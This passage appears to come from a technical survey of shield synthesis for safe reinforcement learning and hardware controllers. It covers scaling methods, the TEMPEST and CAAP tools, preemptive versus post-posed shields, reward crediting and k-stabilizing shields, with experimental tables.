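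These results are only a rough guide for shield synthesis, because a competing tool can stop once it has determined who wins from the initial state. A minimally interfering shield needs the entire winning region. The BDD computation produces this region anyway, but a SAT-based tool that stops at the first winning strategy does not.

### Leaving out variables

Shrinking the model often helps more than improving the algorithm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) computed shields for the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze and must avoid ghosts. Each dot is either present or eaten, so each one doubles the number of states, and a full model of the classic maze has about $10^{50}$ states. The dots affect the score but not the danger, so the shield's model can omit them, which leaves about $10^{12}$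 states.

A simple test identifies variables that can be removed from the model. It keeps the variables in the safety rule, then repeatedly adds any variable that influences the next value of one already kept, until there are none left to add. Removing the rest doesn't change which actions are safe. The dots can be removed because the modelled ghosts react only to positions. If the ghosts sped up when few dots were left, the model would have to keep at least the number of dots.

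### Splitting a rule into parts

Ten rules with five automaton states each can produce a combined automaton with $5^{10}$ (almost ten million) states. It takes much less computation to solve ten small games and allow only the actions that all ten shields allow, but shields computed separately may conflict.

For example, the rule for the 7-litre water tank can be split into "never run dry" and "never overflow", with both parts keeping the requirement that each valve setting last at least three seconds. Each part has a shield, since leaving the valve open forever prevents the tank from running dry and leaving it closed forever prevents an overflow. But if the valve has been closed for a while and 1 litre is left, the two shields together allow no action. The first allows only opening the valve, because another litre may flow out, and the second allows only keeping it closed, because three seconds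 of inflow may add 6 litres. In an 8-litre tank, the second shield would still allow opening the valve at 1 litre, and the two shields never conflict.

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, prove that every shield for the combined rule allows only actions in this intersection. They therefore build a new game in which any action outside the intersection leads to an error state. Solving this game removes the dead ends and gives the maximally permissive shield for all the rules together. This is usually faster than starting from scratch because the algorithm can ignore actions that the separate shields have already ruled out. The iterative method for rules about speed and acceleration saves time in a similar way.

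Jansen and colleagues calculated the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results as if they were independent. This can underestimate the danger for the same reason that the tank's two shields conflict. If there is a ghost at each end of a corridor, the player could escape either ghost alone by running towards the other end, so each separate risk may be zero even though the player is trapped.

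### Computing only the nearby states

A shield needs an answer only for the current state, and distant parts of the model often have no effect on it. Jansen and colleagues looked 10 steps ahead from each decision and ignored every ghost too far away to reach the player in that time. They also tried shielding only some decisions. In a simulated warehouse, forklifts had to deliver packages through a crowded area near the exit, and the shield was active only at the crossings closest to it:

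| Crossings shielded | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score during training | −186 | −27.6 | 303 | 420 |
| Episodes completed successfully | 16% | 31% | 59% | 71% |

Shielding more than eight crossings made little further difference. The shield does nothing to prevent collisions elsewhere in the warehouse, however.

A finite-horizon shield looks only a few steps ahead and treats states beyond that limit as safe. On the cliff road, a shield that looks two steps ahead would therefore let the car reach a speed of 4 with 5 cells left, when it can no longer avoid going over the cliff.

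Corsi and colleagues make the opposite assumption. Their robot explores an unknown area and sees obstacles only within a square around itself. The shield treats everything outside this square as an obstacle, so the robot must always be able to stop or turn before it leaves the square. As the robot moves, cells that the shield had assumed unsafe often turn out to be free. Corsi and colleagues argue that this assumption restricts the robot less than one might expect because distant obstacles hardly affect which actions are safe now.

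### Rules that change at run time

The safety rule for such a robot changes at almost every step as new obstacles come into view. With 20 possible obstacles there are $2^{20}$ (about a million) combinations, which is too many to compute a shield for each in advance. Computing a new shield at every step may take too long.

Corsi and colleagues compute one shield in advance for each possible obstacle, 20 in this example. At each step, they intersect the shields for the obstacles in view and remove the dead ends. Their program stores states and transitions as BDDs. In their experiments, the preparation took a few minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average. Updating was up to five times faster than recomputing the shield. The robot never hit an obstacle. A few seconds per step would be too slow for a car in traffic.

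The method covers only obstacles that engineers listed as possible. It also needs a model of the robot's motion that stays valid while the rules change.

### Rules about numbers

BDDs and SAT solvers work with bits, so quantities in a rule, such as temperatures or distances, normally have to be divided into a grid. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2025) avoids the grid by allowing comparisons such as $y > 1$ directly in a temporal-logic formula. Pranger and Könighofer list this work among the main extensions of shielding because it covers systems with infinitely many states.

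The idea is to replace each comparison with a yes-or-no variable and then work out which combinations of answers are possible. Suppose the environment sets a power limit $x \geq 2$ at each step, and the agent then chooses a heater setting $y$. The setting must always be below the limit, and after a cold reading it must be above 1:

$$G(y < x) \land G(\mathit{cold} \rightarrow X(y > 1)).$$

Let $p$ stand for $y < x$ and $q$ for $y > 1$. If $y$ can be any real number, the agent can always make both true, for example with $y = 1.5$, so a shield exists. If $y$ and $x$ must be whole numbers, the agent can make both true only when $x \geq 3$. The infinitely many limits $x$ therefore reduce to two kinds of environment move, $x = 2$ and $x \geq 3$, and an ordinary game over bits is enough. The environment wins this game by choosing $x = 2$ after a cold reading.

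While the system runs, the shield must turn the chosen answers back into numbers. It uses an arithmetic constraint solver to find a value of $y$ that fits those answers, preferably one close to the value the agent proposed.

With $k$ comparisons, there are $2^k$ combinations of answers. The environment's moves can differ in which combinations they make possible, so the method may have to handle up to $2^{2^k}$ kinds of move. The problem also becomes undecidable in general if formulas can compare a number's values at different steps, which a rule about a car's changing position would often need.

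### TEMPEST and TempestPy

TEMPEST is a shield-synthesis tool built on Storm, a program that calculates probabilities in Markov decision processes. TEMPEST also handles games with both adversarial players and random events. The user describes the environment in the modelling language PRISM and gives a safety property, and TEMPEST computes a shield that blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. Könighofer and colleagues (2025) used TEMPEST to compute shields of this kind for the drone demonstrations.

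TEMPEST used to produce a table that users had to load into their own learning program. Pranger and Könighofer removed this step in 2026 with TempestPy, a Python library for Gymnasium, the standard interface between learning agents and simulated environments. Users can now create a shield in a few lines of code by specifying the model file, a property such as the minimum probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, and a threshold such as 0.05. For a collection of grid worlds, the library also writes the PRISM model automatically. In one of these grid worlds, an agent with a worst-case shield quickly learned to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent, while an agent without a shield was still being caught regularly at the end of training.

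The 2026 version also improves the numerical methods for games. Ordinary methods approach the true risk gradually and may stop while their estimate is still too low, in which case the shield allows actions it should block. The new methods bound the error in the estimate. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with the same problem by computing an upper bound on the risk.

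TEMPEST still stores every state individually. Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that this restricts it to small state spaces, and they plan to add symbolic methods.

### UPPAAL COSHY and CAAP

UPPAAL COSHY estimates the transitions of its grids by simulation, so the evidence that its shields are safe is only statistical. The grids can have more than a million cells, and storing the allowed actions for each cell takes a lot of memory on a small embedded computer.

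Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions. On the cliff road at speed 4, for example, the shield allows nothing below 6 cells, braking from 6, holding from 10 and accelerating from 15. Three comparisons can therefore replace a table with one row per distance. An algorithm called CAAP does this in any number of dimensions. It starts with one cell and extends it, one dimension at a time, into the largest box it can find. Brorholt and colleagues (2025) give three conditions for each extension:

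- All cells in the box allow the same actions.
- The box does not overlap a finished box.
- What remains of any region that the box cuts into is still a single box, so that the number of regions never grows.

The result is a decision tree whose nodes test conditions such as $v < 3$. It allows exactly the same actions as the original table, but it is not always the smallest possible tree.

| Model | Cells | Synthesis time | Regions after CAAP | CAAP time |
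|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 | 0.1 s |

The voltage converter took about 70 times as long per cell as the ball. Its behaviour is much more random, so the program ran 20 simulations from each starting point instead of one. None of the shields allowed a violation in 10,000 test runs, which puts the risk below about 0.05% per run with 99% confidence. An agent that learned to play the ball game with the compact shield needed about 35 hits to keep the ball bouncing for two minutes.

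CAAP makes the finished shield smaller but does not make synthesis cheaper, since COSHY has to solve the game on the full grid first.

### Where "billions of states" comes from

Könighofer and colleagues (2025) write that state-of-the-art shielding can handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more. They cite Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, the published version of the *Pac-Man* study. Its model has about $10^{12}$ states, which is more than "billions" suggests. But the model is a Markov decision process in which the ghosts move with probabilities learned from observation, and nobody solved it as a whole.

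Jansen and colleagues calculated the risk of each decision in a separate small model that covered only the next 10 steps, and they report sizes of roughly a million states for these models. The table shows how much work this took on a single processor core, and how often the player won during 300 training games:

| Maze | Ghosts | Separate calculations | Time | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
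|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 10 min | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 18 min | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 1 h 1 min | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 5 h 32 min | 0% | 0% |

In the largest maze, each calculation took 0.07 seconds on average, so most of the models were probably much smaller than a million states. The shield raised the average score there from −129 to 340, but the player never won. Jansen and colleagues explain that, with three or four ghosts, looking 10 steps ahead is not enough to avoid being surrounded.

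The shield also gives a weaker guarantee than a safety game does. It allows an action if its risk is at most $1/\delta$ times the lowest risk available, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 0.5$ and a lowest available risk of 10%, it would allow an action with a risk of 20%. If some action carries no risk within the next 10 steps, the shield blocks every action that does, as a worst-case shield with the same horizon would. But it can still allow an action that leads to an unavoidable violation after step 10.

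Models that programs solve as a whole are much smaller. The environments in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* have between 81 and about 100,000 states, and the largest is also a version of *Pac-Man*. The largest grid for the bouncing ball had only a few million cells.

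## Placing the shield before or after the learning agent

The winning region determines which actions are safe, but often several are, and either the agent or the shield has to pick one. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two arrangements. A preemptive shield comes before the agent and gives it the set of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield comes after the agent and replaces the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe.

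### Two machines from one winning region

Both shields are finite-state machines that have the same states as the product game and start at $g_0$. In state $g$ with label $l$, the preemptive shield outputs the set $\lambda_{pre}(g, l) = \sigma_W(g, l)$, where $\sigma_W$ is the maximally permissive strategy. After the agent picks an action $a$ from this set, the shield moves to $\delta_G(g, l, a)$.

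The post-posed shield also receives the agent's proposed action $a$, and it outputs a single action:

$$\lambda_{post}(g, l, a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \delta_G(g, l, a) \in W, \\ a' & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $a'$ is an action that the engineers fix in advance from those with $\delta_G(g, l, a') \in W$. The shield then moves to $\delta_G(g, l, \lambda_{post}(g, l, a))$, so its state reflects the action the system executes rather than the one the agent proposed.

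On the cliff road, at speed 4 with 10 cells left, the preemptive shield outputs the set {brake, hold}. The post-posed shield lets either of these actions through and replaces "accelerate" with one of them, say "hold".

The two machines need their inputs at different times:

| | Preemptive shield | Post-posed shield |
|---|---|---|
| Input before the output | label | label and proposed action |
| Output | set of actions | one action |
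| Input after the output | action the agent picked | none |

The preemptive shield needs to see which action the agent chose to keep track of the game. If it allows both valve settings in the water tank, its next state depends on whether the agent moved the valve, because moving it starts a new three-second period.

Both shields keep play in $W$, because the system executes only actions from $\sigma_W(g, l)$, which is never empty in $W$. They also allow the same plays, since an agent with a post-posed shield can propose any safe action and the shield will pass it on.

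The best achievable return is therefore the same for both. But the preemptive shield protects the system only if the agent's software chooses from the set of allowed actions. A post-posed shield checks the chosen action itself, so it also catches unsafe actions caused by bugs in that software.

### Ranked proposals

If an agent proposes only one action and it is unsafe, the shield chooses the replacement without any information about how the agent ranks the other actions. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a ranking $(a^1, \ldots, a^k)$ with its most preferred action first. The shield executes the first safe action in the ranking and picks one itself only if all $k$ are unsafe. If the ranking contains every action, the shield executes the agent's highest-ranked safe action, which a greedy agent would also have picked from the set of safe actions a preemptive shield provides.

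Rankings can also speed up learning, because the agent can update its estimates of several actions in one step. If it ranks three actions and all three are unsafe, it can make four updates, one for each rejected action and one for the action the shield executed.

### Crediting a replaced action

Suppose the car proposes "accelerate", the shield executes "hold", and the environment returns a reward $r$. The agent uses $r$ to update its estimate for "hold". Alshiekh and colleagues give two options for "accelerate". The agent can assign it a negative reward as punishment, and so learn to avoid it without ever going over the cliff. Or it can assign it the same reward $r$, which gives the agent no reason to propose "hold" instead. This does no harm as long as the shield keeps replacing "accelerate" with "hold".

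Placing the shield after the agent can hide information that the agent needs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies continuous actions, where a shield usually replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Suppose steering angles up to 10 degrees are safe and 5 degrees would be best. Proposals of 40 and 45 degrees both become 10 degrees and earn the same return, so an agent that proposes 45 degrees has no sign that a smaller angle would be better. The paper calls this action aliasing. In a simulated quadrotor task, it left the agent proposing an unsafe action whose replacement was not the best safe action.

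The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, such as $w\,\lVert u - u' \rVert^2$ for a proposal $u$, a replacement $u'$ and a weight $w$. A proposal of 40 degrees then receives a smaller penalty than one of 45, so the agent's proposals gradually move towards the safe range. In principle, the penalty doesn't change which behaviour is best, because an agent that can tell which actions are safe can avoid it entirely.

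Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action the shield executed, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives similar advice. But Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, point out that the right choice depends on the learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), learn only from actions their current policy generated, so they must store the proposed action with the outcome of the executed one, as if the shield were part of the environment. Off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, can also learn from actions their current policy didn't generate, so they can store either the proposed or the executed action. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) includes setups that store the proposed action for both types of algorithm,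 with and without a punishment.

### Why the shield stays on after training

Neither method of assigning reward when the shield replaces an action guarantees that the trained agent will be safe without the shield. If the agent receives the replacement action's reward for proposing an unsafe action, an optimal policy can include the unsafe action. Punishing the agent for unsafe actions discourages them, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that the final policy may still contain them.

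An agent behind a preemptive shield never executes blocked actions, so it learns nothing about them. Suppose each step gives a reward of -1 and all of the agent's value estimates start at zero. Every action it tries soon has a negative estimate, while the blocked actions stay at zero. If engineers then remove the shield, the agent will rate the blocked actions highest.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured what happens without the protection. They trained a simulated drone to fly a figure-eight path within limits on its position, speed and tilt. A safety filter, which works like a post-posed shield but plans ahead at every step, corrected its actions during training. The agent also paid a penalty for each correction. The highest possible score was 250:

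| Penalty weight | Score with filter | Score after removing the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Agents trained with small penalties came to depend on the filter. Large penalties prevented the collapse in score, but agents trained with them still violated the limits when the filter was turned off.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) instead allows engineers to discard the shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy, or to keep it as a monitor, which the paper recommends especially for policies without a safety guarantee. Discarding it is safe if the policy is a fixed table and the shield has approved every entry the system could use. With a neural network, engineers usually can't check every possible input this way, and an agent that continues to learn may change its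 choices.

### What each placement requires of the agent

A preemptive shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts an action mask, which marks each action as allowed or forbidden. PPO and deep Q-learning (Q-learning with a neural network) have versions that accept masks. Könighofer and colleagues warn that the shield can be difficult to integrate with algorithms that lack such versions. Masks also suit a short list of actions better than a continuous range.

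A post-posed shield works with any algorithm because it only overwrites the agent's output. It also works with a finished policy that engineers cannot retrain, and the agent needs no information about the shield. However, Pranger and Könighofer say that it may bias the learning signal.

Part of this bias comes from exploration. Suppose an agent chooses uniformly at random among eight actions, four of them unsafe, and the shield always replaces the unsafe ones with the same safe action. The agent then executes that action five times out of eight and each of the other three safe actions once in eight. With a preemptive shield, it would execute each safe action a quarter of the time.

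An agent that is unaware of the shield can also see the same action have different effects in what looks like the same state. If the grid-world robot keeps choosing to wait on a bomb, the shield allows this at first and then moves the robot off. The robot's position is the same both times, so an agent that observes only its position cannot predict what waiting will do. Learning algorithms that converge on ordinary Markov decision processes also converge with either kind of shield, provided that the agent observes the shield's state and the replacement rule stays fixed.

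Engineers can choose the replacement action in several ways. Könighofer and colleagues suggest an action similar to the agent's proposal. Pranger and Könighofer list a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, and the safe action with the highest estimated value according to the agent. Any of these keeps the system safe if the replacement lies in $\sigma_W(g, l)$, but their performance can differ greatly.

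### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five tasks. Two were grid worlds in which a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall. The smaller grid also contained four bombs, and the larger one had an opponent that circled the centre. Shield synthesis took 2 seconds for the smaller grid and 0.6 seconds for the larger.

In the driving task, a car had to go around a block clockwise. It moved 3 pixels per step, could turn by at most 7.5 degrees, and chose between eight headings. The rules for *Seaquest* required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, and prohibited surfacing when it had enough oxygen and no divers on board. In the water tank, the agent had to learn how energy use depended on the water level.

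| Task | Versions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid | no shield; no shield, large penalties; shield with rankings of three and punishments | shield learned fastest; large penalties without a shield kept the agent below the maximum reward |
| 15 × 9 grid | no shield; shield with single proposals or rankings of three, with or without punishments | only rankings of three without punishments led to the optimal path |
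| Driving | no shield; shield without punishments | shielded car learned faster and never crashed |
| *Seaquest* | no shield; shield | same score, but no violations with the shield |
| Water tank | two learning algorithms, each with and without a shield | all found an optimal policy, much sooner with the shield |

The larger grid suggests that punishments can hinder learning even if they leave the best policy unchanged, possibly because they discourage the agent from exploring near danger, where the shortest path may lie. This is consistent with the case for penalties against action aliasing, because a robot with four possible moves can soon try them all, while an agent with continuous actions needs a signal for which way to adjust them.

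These experiments show that a shield can prevent violations without slowing learning, but they do not compare the two placements. Alshiekh and colleagues synthesized both kinds of shield for the car, yet their results include only one shielded version.

### Two meanings of "post-shielding"

Brorholt and colleagues (2023) compared what they call pre-shielding and post-shielding, but the two differ in both what the shield does and when it is active. Their pre-shield gives the agent a set of safe actions from the start of training, while their post-shield replaces unsafe actions and engineers add it only after training. The post-posed shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, however, can be active from the start of training.

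| | Shield active during and after training | Shield active only after training |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses from a safe set | preemptive shield; pre-shield of Brorholt and colleagues | not tested in either work |
| Shield replaces unsafe actions | post-posed shield during learning | post-shield of Brorholt and colleagues; post-posed shield on a fixed policy |

They tested five systems, including the bouncing ball, the voltage converter and the cruise control, in which the car should also stay as close as possible to the one ahead. They trained each agent ten times and evaluated every result on 1,000 runs. Unshielded agents with small penalties for violations had the lowest costs but broke the safety rules. Among the shielded agents, those with a pre-shield performed better than those with a post-shield.

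For the cruise control, they also tried several ways for the post-shield to choose between safe actions. Lower costs are better:

| Choice of replacement | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| random | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| agent's own estimates | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| none needed: pre-shield during training | 6,912 | not applicable |

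The pre-shielded agent's cost was 39% lower than with a post-shield that chose at random and 36% lower than with the best post-shield. A post-shield that followed the agent's own estimates did slightly worse than one that chose at random. (The paper prints the change in cost as −1.1%, but its cost figures give +1.1%.) The agent had learned these estimates without a shield, so they did not account for the shield's later corrections.

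Adding a shield only after training can leave a robot stuck. In the icy bridge example from an earlier section, the shield blocks the bridge, leaving only the much longer road. A robot trained without the shield always heads for the bridge. If the shield replaces the blocked action with "reverse", the robot backs up one step, drives forward again, and repeats this forever. A robot trained with the shield can learn to take the road, whether the shield is placed before or after the learning agent.

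### Separating timing from position

To find out whether timing or position caused the difference, one has to change only one of them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues kept the filter after the agent and varied whether it was active during training. The versions with the filter also paid penalties for corrections and started each training episode from a state that the filter could keep safe. All versions had the filter on in the final test:

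| | Simulation (maximum 250) | Real drone (maximum 375) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without filter | 200.2 | 263.5 |
| Trained without filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 311.7 |
| Trained with filter, best penalty for corrections | 214.1 | 316.1 |

Filtering earlier helped by 7% in simulation and 20% on the real drone. Most of this advantage disappeared when the unfiltered agent was penalized for each violation. In simulation, the remaining difference of about 4 points is small compared with the standard deviation of about 14. But the penalized agent violated the limits in 67% of its training steps, against 0.22% for the agent with the filter, which would usually be reason enough to use the filter on a real drone.

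Training with the filter took about five times as long per step in simulation, because the filter had to solve an optimization problem. A precomputed shield, which only looks up its answer, would add much less time. The agent with all three changes reached 80% of its final score ten times faster than the ordinary agent. Without the changes, the drone flew more jerkily in the final test because the agent kept choosing actions that would break a limit and the filter kept blocking them, which control engineers call chattering.

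*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with its own benchmark, varied the shield's position instead. It compared masking, a form of preemptive shielding, with two ways of correcting the agent's action after it chooses. Replacing unsafe actions worked better than masking them or projecting them onto the closest safe action. The advantage that Brorholt and colleagues found therefore probably comes more from training with the shield than from placing it before the agent, though results on a few benchmarks can't show this for every task.

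Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to train with a shield after the agent. The learning algorithm can treat the shield's correction as part of the environment, or it can build the correction into the policy and calculate how a change in the proposed action affects the executed one. They prove that the best achievable value is the same either way. In their experiments, action aliasing did more damage when the correction was part of the policy, but with suitable penalties this version matched or outperformed the other in a range of tasks.

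### Agents that engineers cannot retrain

Sometimes a policy can't be trained with a shield because it already exists. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers policies trained in simulation, which may become unsafe on a real robot because the simulation never matches reality exactly. A post-posed shield can keep such a robot safe, but most intervene only when the agent is about to take an unsafe action, and by then the remaining safe actions may all be poor.

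A badly chosen correction can be worse than none. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two kinds of shield on trained agents that managed the blood sugar of simulated diabetes patients. One followed fixed rules, and the other used predictions to adjust the agent's action probabilities. The fixed rules often made control worse than no shield. They responded to high blood sugar with large doses of insulin, which pushed it too low, and then recommended a meal, which raised it again. The predictive shield did better in most settings, but the fixed rules could do better when the agent was poor, because the predictive shield still relied on the agent's proposals. Neither shield came from a safety game, so neither had the guarantee that a replacement in $\sigma_W(g, l)$ provides.

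Engineers may also be able to repair the controller itself. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares this with shielding over 200 runs for each benchmark and arrangement of obstacles. In one arrangement, the repaired controller succeeded in every run and the shielded one in 97%. The repaired controller also had a higher average reward (54.59 compared with 51.30) and took less time in total (95.7 seconds compared with 573.2). Repair is needed only once for each new obstacle, whereas this shield had to check and correct the controller every time it met the same obstacle. The time difference would therefore be smaller for a system that rarely meets an obstacle twice, or for a shield that engineers have computed in advance.

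## k-stabilizing and admissible shields

A learning agent observes the result when the shield replaces its action, so it can continue from the real state. A chip may get no such feedback, in which case it continues as if the shield had not changed its output, and its next outputs may not fit the corrected one. The shields that Bloem and colleagues designed for hardware in 2015 therefore have to correct errors and then return control to the chip as soon as possible.

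### A shield without an environment model

The shield treats the chip's design as a black box, for example because another company supplied it without revealing its internals. At each step, the design reads an input and produces an output. The shield reads both and must produce a corrected output in the same step. Unlike some of the enforcement methods in the next section, it cannot halt the design or delay an output until it has seen more. There is no abstract model of the environment, so any input can follow any other. Because the shield has to work for every environment and every design, engineers can certify it for the critical rules without examining the design.

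In one example, a controller sets the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. We can write its output as two letters, so that *gr* means green for the highway and red for the farm road. The input shows whether an emergency vehicle is approaching. The shield enforces three rules:

1. The output is never *gg*.
2. If an emergency vehicle is approaching, the output is *rr*.
3. The lights never switch directly between *gr* and *rg*, but always pass through *rr*.

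The first two rules are invariants, so a shield for them needs no memory. Let $p$, $h$ and $f$ be 1 if an emergency vehicle is approaching, the highway has a green light, and the farm road has a green light. The corrected lights are

$$h' = \neg p \land h, \qquad f' = \neg p \land \neg h \land f.$$

This circuit has only three logic gates. It passes on every output the two rules allow, changes *gg* to *gr* in normal traffic, and turns both lights red for an emergency vehicle.

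Rule 3 depends on the previous output, so the shield needs a safety automaton. Its safe states are $H$ (the highway has green), $F$ (the farm road has green) and $B$ (both have red).

As in the game for learning agents, an output counts as an error as soon as it takes the automaton out of the winning region, even if it has not broken a rule yet.

### What "as little as possible" means

A shield that always outputs *rr* satisfies all three rules, but no car ever gets across. The shield should therefore change the design's outputs as little as possible. Bloem and colleagues express this as a condition on every trace:

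$$\text{distance}(\text{design's outputs}, \text{shield's outputs}) \;\leq\; \text{severity}(\text{design's violations}).$$

The distance starts at zero, grows whenever the two outputs differ, and never falls. The severity is zero for a trace that satisfies the rule. A shield that meets this condition cannot interfere while a violation is still avoidable, because the design might then go on to satisfy the rule, and the distance would be positive with a severity of zero.

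The condition leaves open how to measure distance and severity, and the choice matters. In a longer version of the work from 2017, Bloem and colleagues compare two shields for the traffic lights, without emergency vehicles:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | *rr* | *gg* | *gr* | *gr* | *rr* |
| Shield A | *rr* | *rg* | *rr* | *gr* | *rr* |
| Shield B | *rr* | *rr* | *gr* | *gr* | *rr* |

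At step 2, shield A changes only one light. But the controller's next output is *gr*, which cannot directly follow *rg*, so shield A has to correct again. Shield B changes both lights at step 2 and can then leave all later outputs unchanged. Each shield changes two lights in total, but shield A deviates for two steps and shield B for one.

The shield has to choose its output at step 2, without information about later steps. Bloem and colleagues treat an error as a transmission fault that replaces a correct output with a wrong one. The output *gg* could have replaced *rr*, *gr* or *rg*, and the shield has no way to determine which. If it picks the wrong one, it may have to change later outputs that are correct.

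### The limit of k steps

A shield is $k$-stabilizing if it deviates from the design for at most $k$ consecutive steps after each error, counting the step of the error. In the original version, if a second error occurs during the recovery period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rule but may deviate without limit from then on. A 1-stabilizing shield never enters this mode because its recovery period ends with the step of the error. The 2017 version also includes shields that have no fail-safe mode and instead start a new recovery period after a second error.

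To compute a $k$-stabilizing shield, Bloem and colleagues build a safety game in which the opponent chooses both the input and the design's output, and the shield then chooses the corrected output. Each game state has three parts:

1. **A violation monitor** keeps the set of automaton states that the design could be in, along with a counter $c$ that starts at 0. If the design's output is correct from at least one state in the set, the monitor moves on from those states, drops the others, and lowers $c$ by 1 unless it is already 0. If the output is wrong from every state in the set, the monitor moves to all the states that a correct output could have reached and sets $c$ to $k$. If $c$ was still above 1 at that point, it enters the fail-safe mode instead.
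2. **A deviation monitor** records in one bit whether the last corrected output differed from the design's output.
3. **The safety automaton** reads the inputs and the corrected outputs.

The shield loses if the safety automaton leaves its safe states, or if the deviation bit is set while $c = 0$. The program first solves this game for $k = 1$ and raises $k$ by 1 each time the shield cannot win.

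The violation monitor counts a new error only if the design's output is wrong from every state the monitor is tracking. Otherwise, the shield could use up its allowed deviation on errors that never happened.

If engineers have already proved that the design satisfies some of the rules, they can add a fourth part that lets the shield win if the design breaks one of those rules. This resembles the paradise state in the game for learning agents. The fourth part gives the shield more freedom and can reduce the shield's size, but none of the experiments used it.

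### A trace through the game

Bloem and colleagues tested the traffic-light shield on a controller in which they had planted two bugs. If the last car leaves the farm road at a particular moment, the controller switches directly from *rg* to *gr*. And when an emergency vehicle approaches, it turns only the highway light red. The shield is 1-stabilizing:

| Step | Emergency vehicle | States before the step | Controller | Shield | $c$ after the step |
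|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | no | $F$ | *rg* | *rg* | 0 |
| 7 | no | $F$ | *gr* | *rr* | 1 |
| 8 | no | $F$, $B$ | *gr* | *gr* | 0 |
| 9 | no | $H$ | *gr* | *gr* | 0 |
| … | | | | | |
| 12 | yes | $B$ | *rg* | *rr* | 1 |
| 13 | no | $B$ | *rr* | *rr* | 0 |

At step 7, *gr* is wrong because the farm road still has a green light. The correct outputs were *rg* and *rr*, so the monitor continues with both $F$ and $B$. At step 8, *gr* is wrong from $F$ but correct from $B$, so the monitor drops $F$, which resolves the uncertainty.

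The shield outputs *rr* at step 7 because, if it chose *rg*, it would face *gr* at step 8 with its recovery period over. It would then lose the game, since it would have to either break rule 3 or deviate without permission. With $k = 2$, it could have chosen *rg* at step 7 and used the second recovery step to output *rr*.

### Benchmark results

The traffic-light shield took a fraction of a second to compute. It needs 5 memory bits and 41 logic gates, though a three-state machine behaves the same way.

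A harder benchmark was an arbiter that decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection, the AMBA bus. Under one rule, once a locked transfer of four units has started, no other transfer may start until it ends. Bloem and colleagues added a counting bug that made the arbiter start the next transfer one step too early. The shield blocked this start and had to change no other output. But the arbiter continued as if the blocked transfer were running, so the bus stayed idle for three more steps. The number $k$ limits how long the shield's outputs may differ from the arbiter's, but the disruption an error causes can last much longer.

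They then combined several of the arbiter's rules. The last two columns come from the 2017 experiments:

| Rules | Automaton states | $k$ with fail-safe mode | Time | $k$ without it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 s | 2 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 1 | 0.1 s | 5 | 0.3 s |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 2 | 7.8 s | 2 | 12 s |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 2 | 65 s | 5 | 117 s |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 2 | 242 s | 5 | 325 s |

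Dropping the fail-safe mode often increases $k$, but synthesis took less than twice as long in most of these cases. For three other combinations, the 2015 program found no shield within an hour.

A third experiment used ten common patterns of temporal-logic rules, with a time limit for anything that had to happen eventually. For "$p$ happens within 256 steps", synthesis took 33 seconds and the shield had 134 gates. For a rule that $p$ must follow $q$ within a time limit and before $r$, the shield had 2,901 gates with a limit of 12 steps and 13,140 with a limit of 16. The results differ because an error leaves few possible states for some rules and many for others.

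### A drone that never catches up

Some rules have no $k$-stabilizing shield for any $k$. Suppose a design must run in mode A forever or in mode B forever, but its first output belongs to neither mode. The shield has to pick a mode. If the design then stays in the other mode forever, the shield has to deviate forever, although the design has made only one error.

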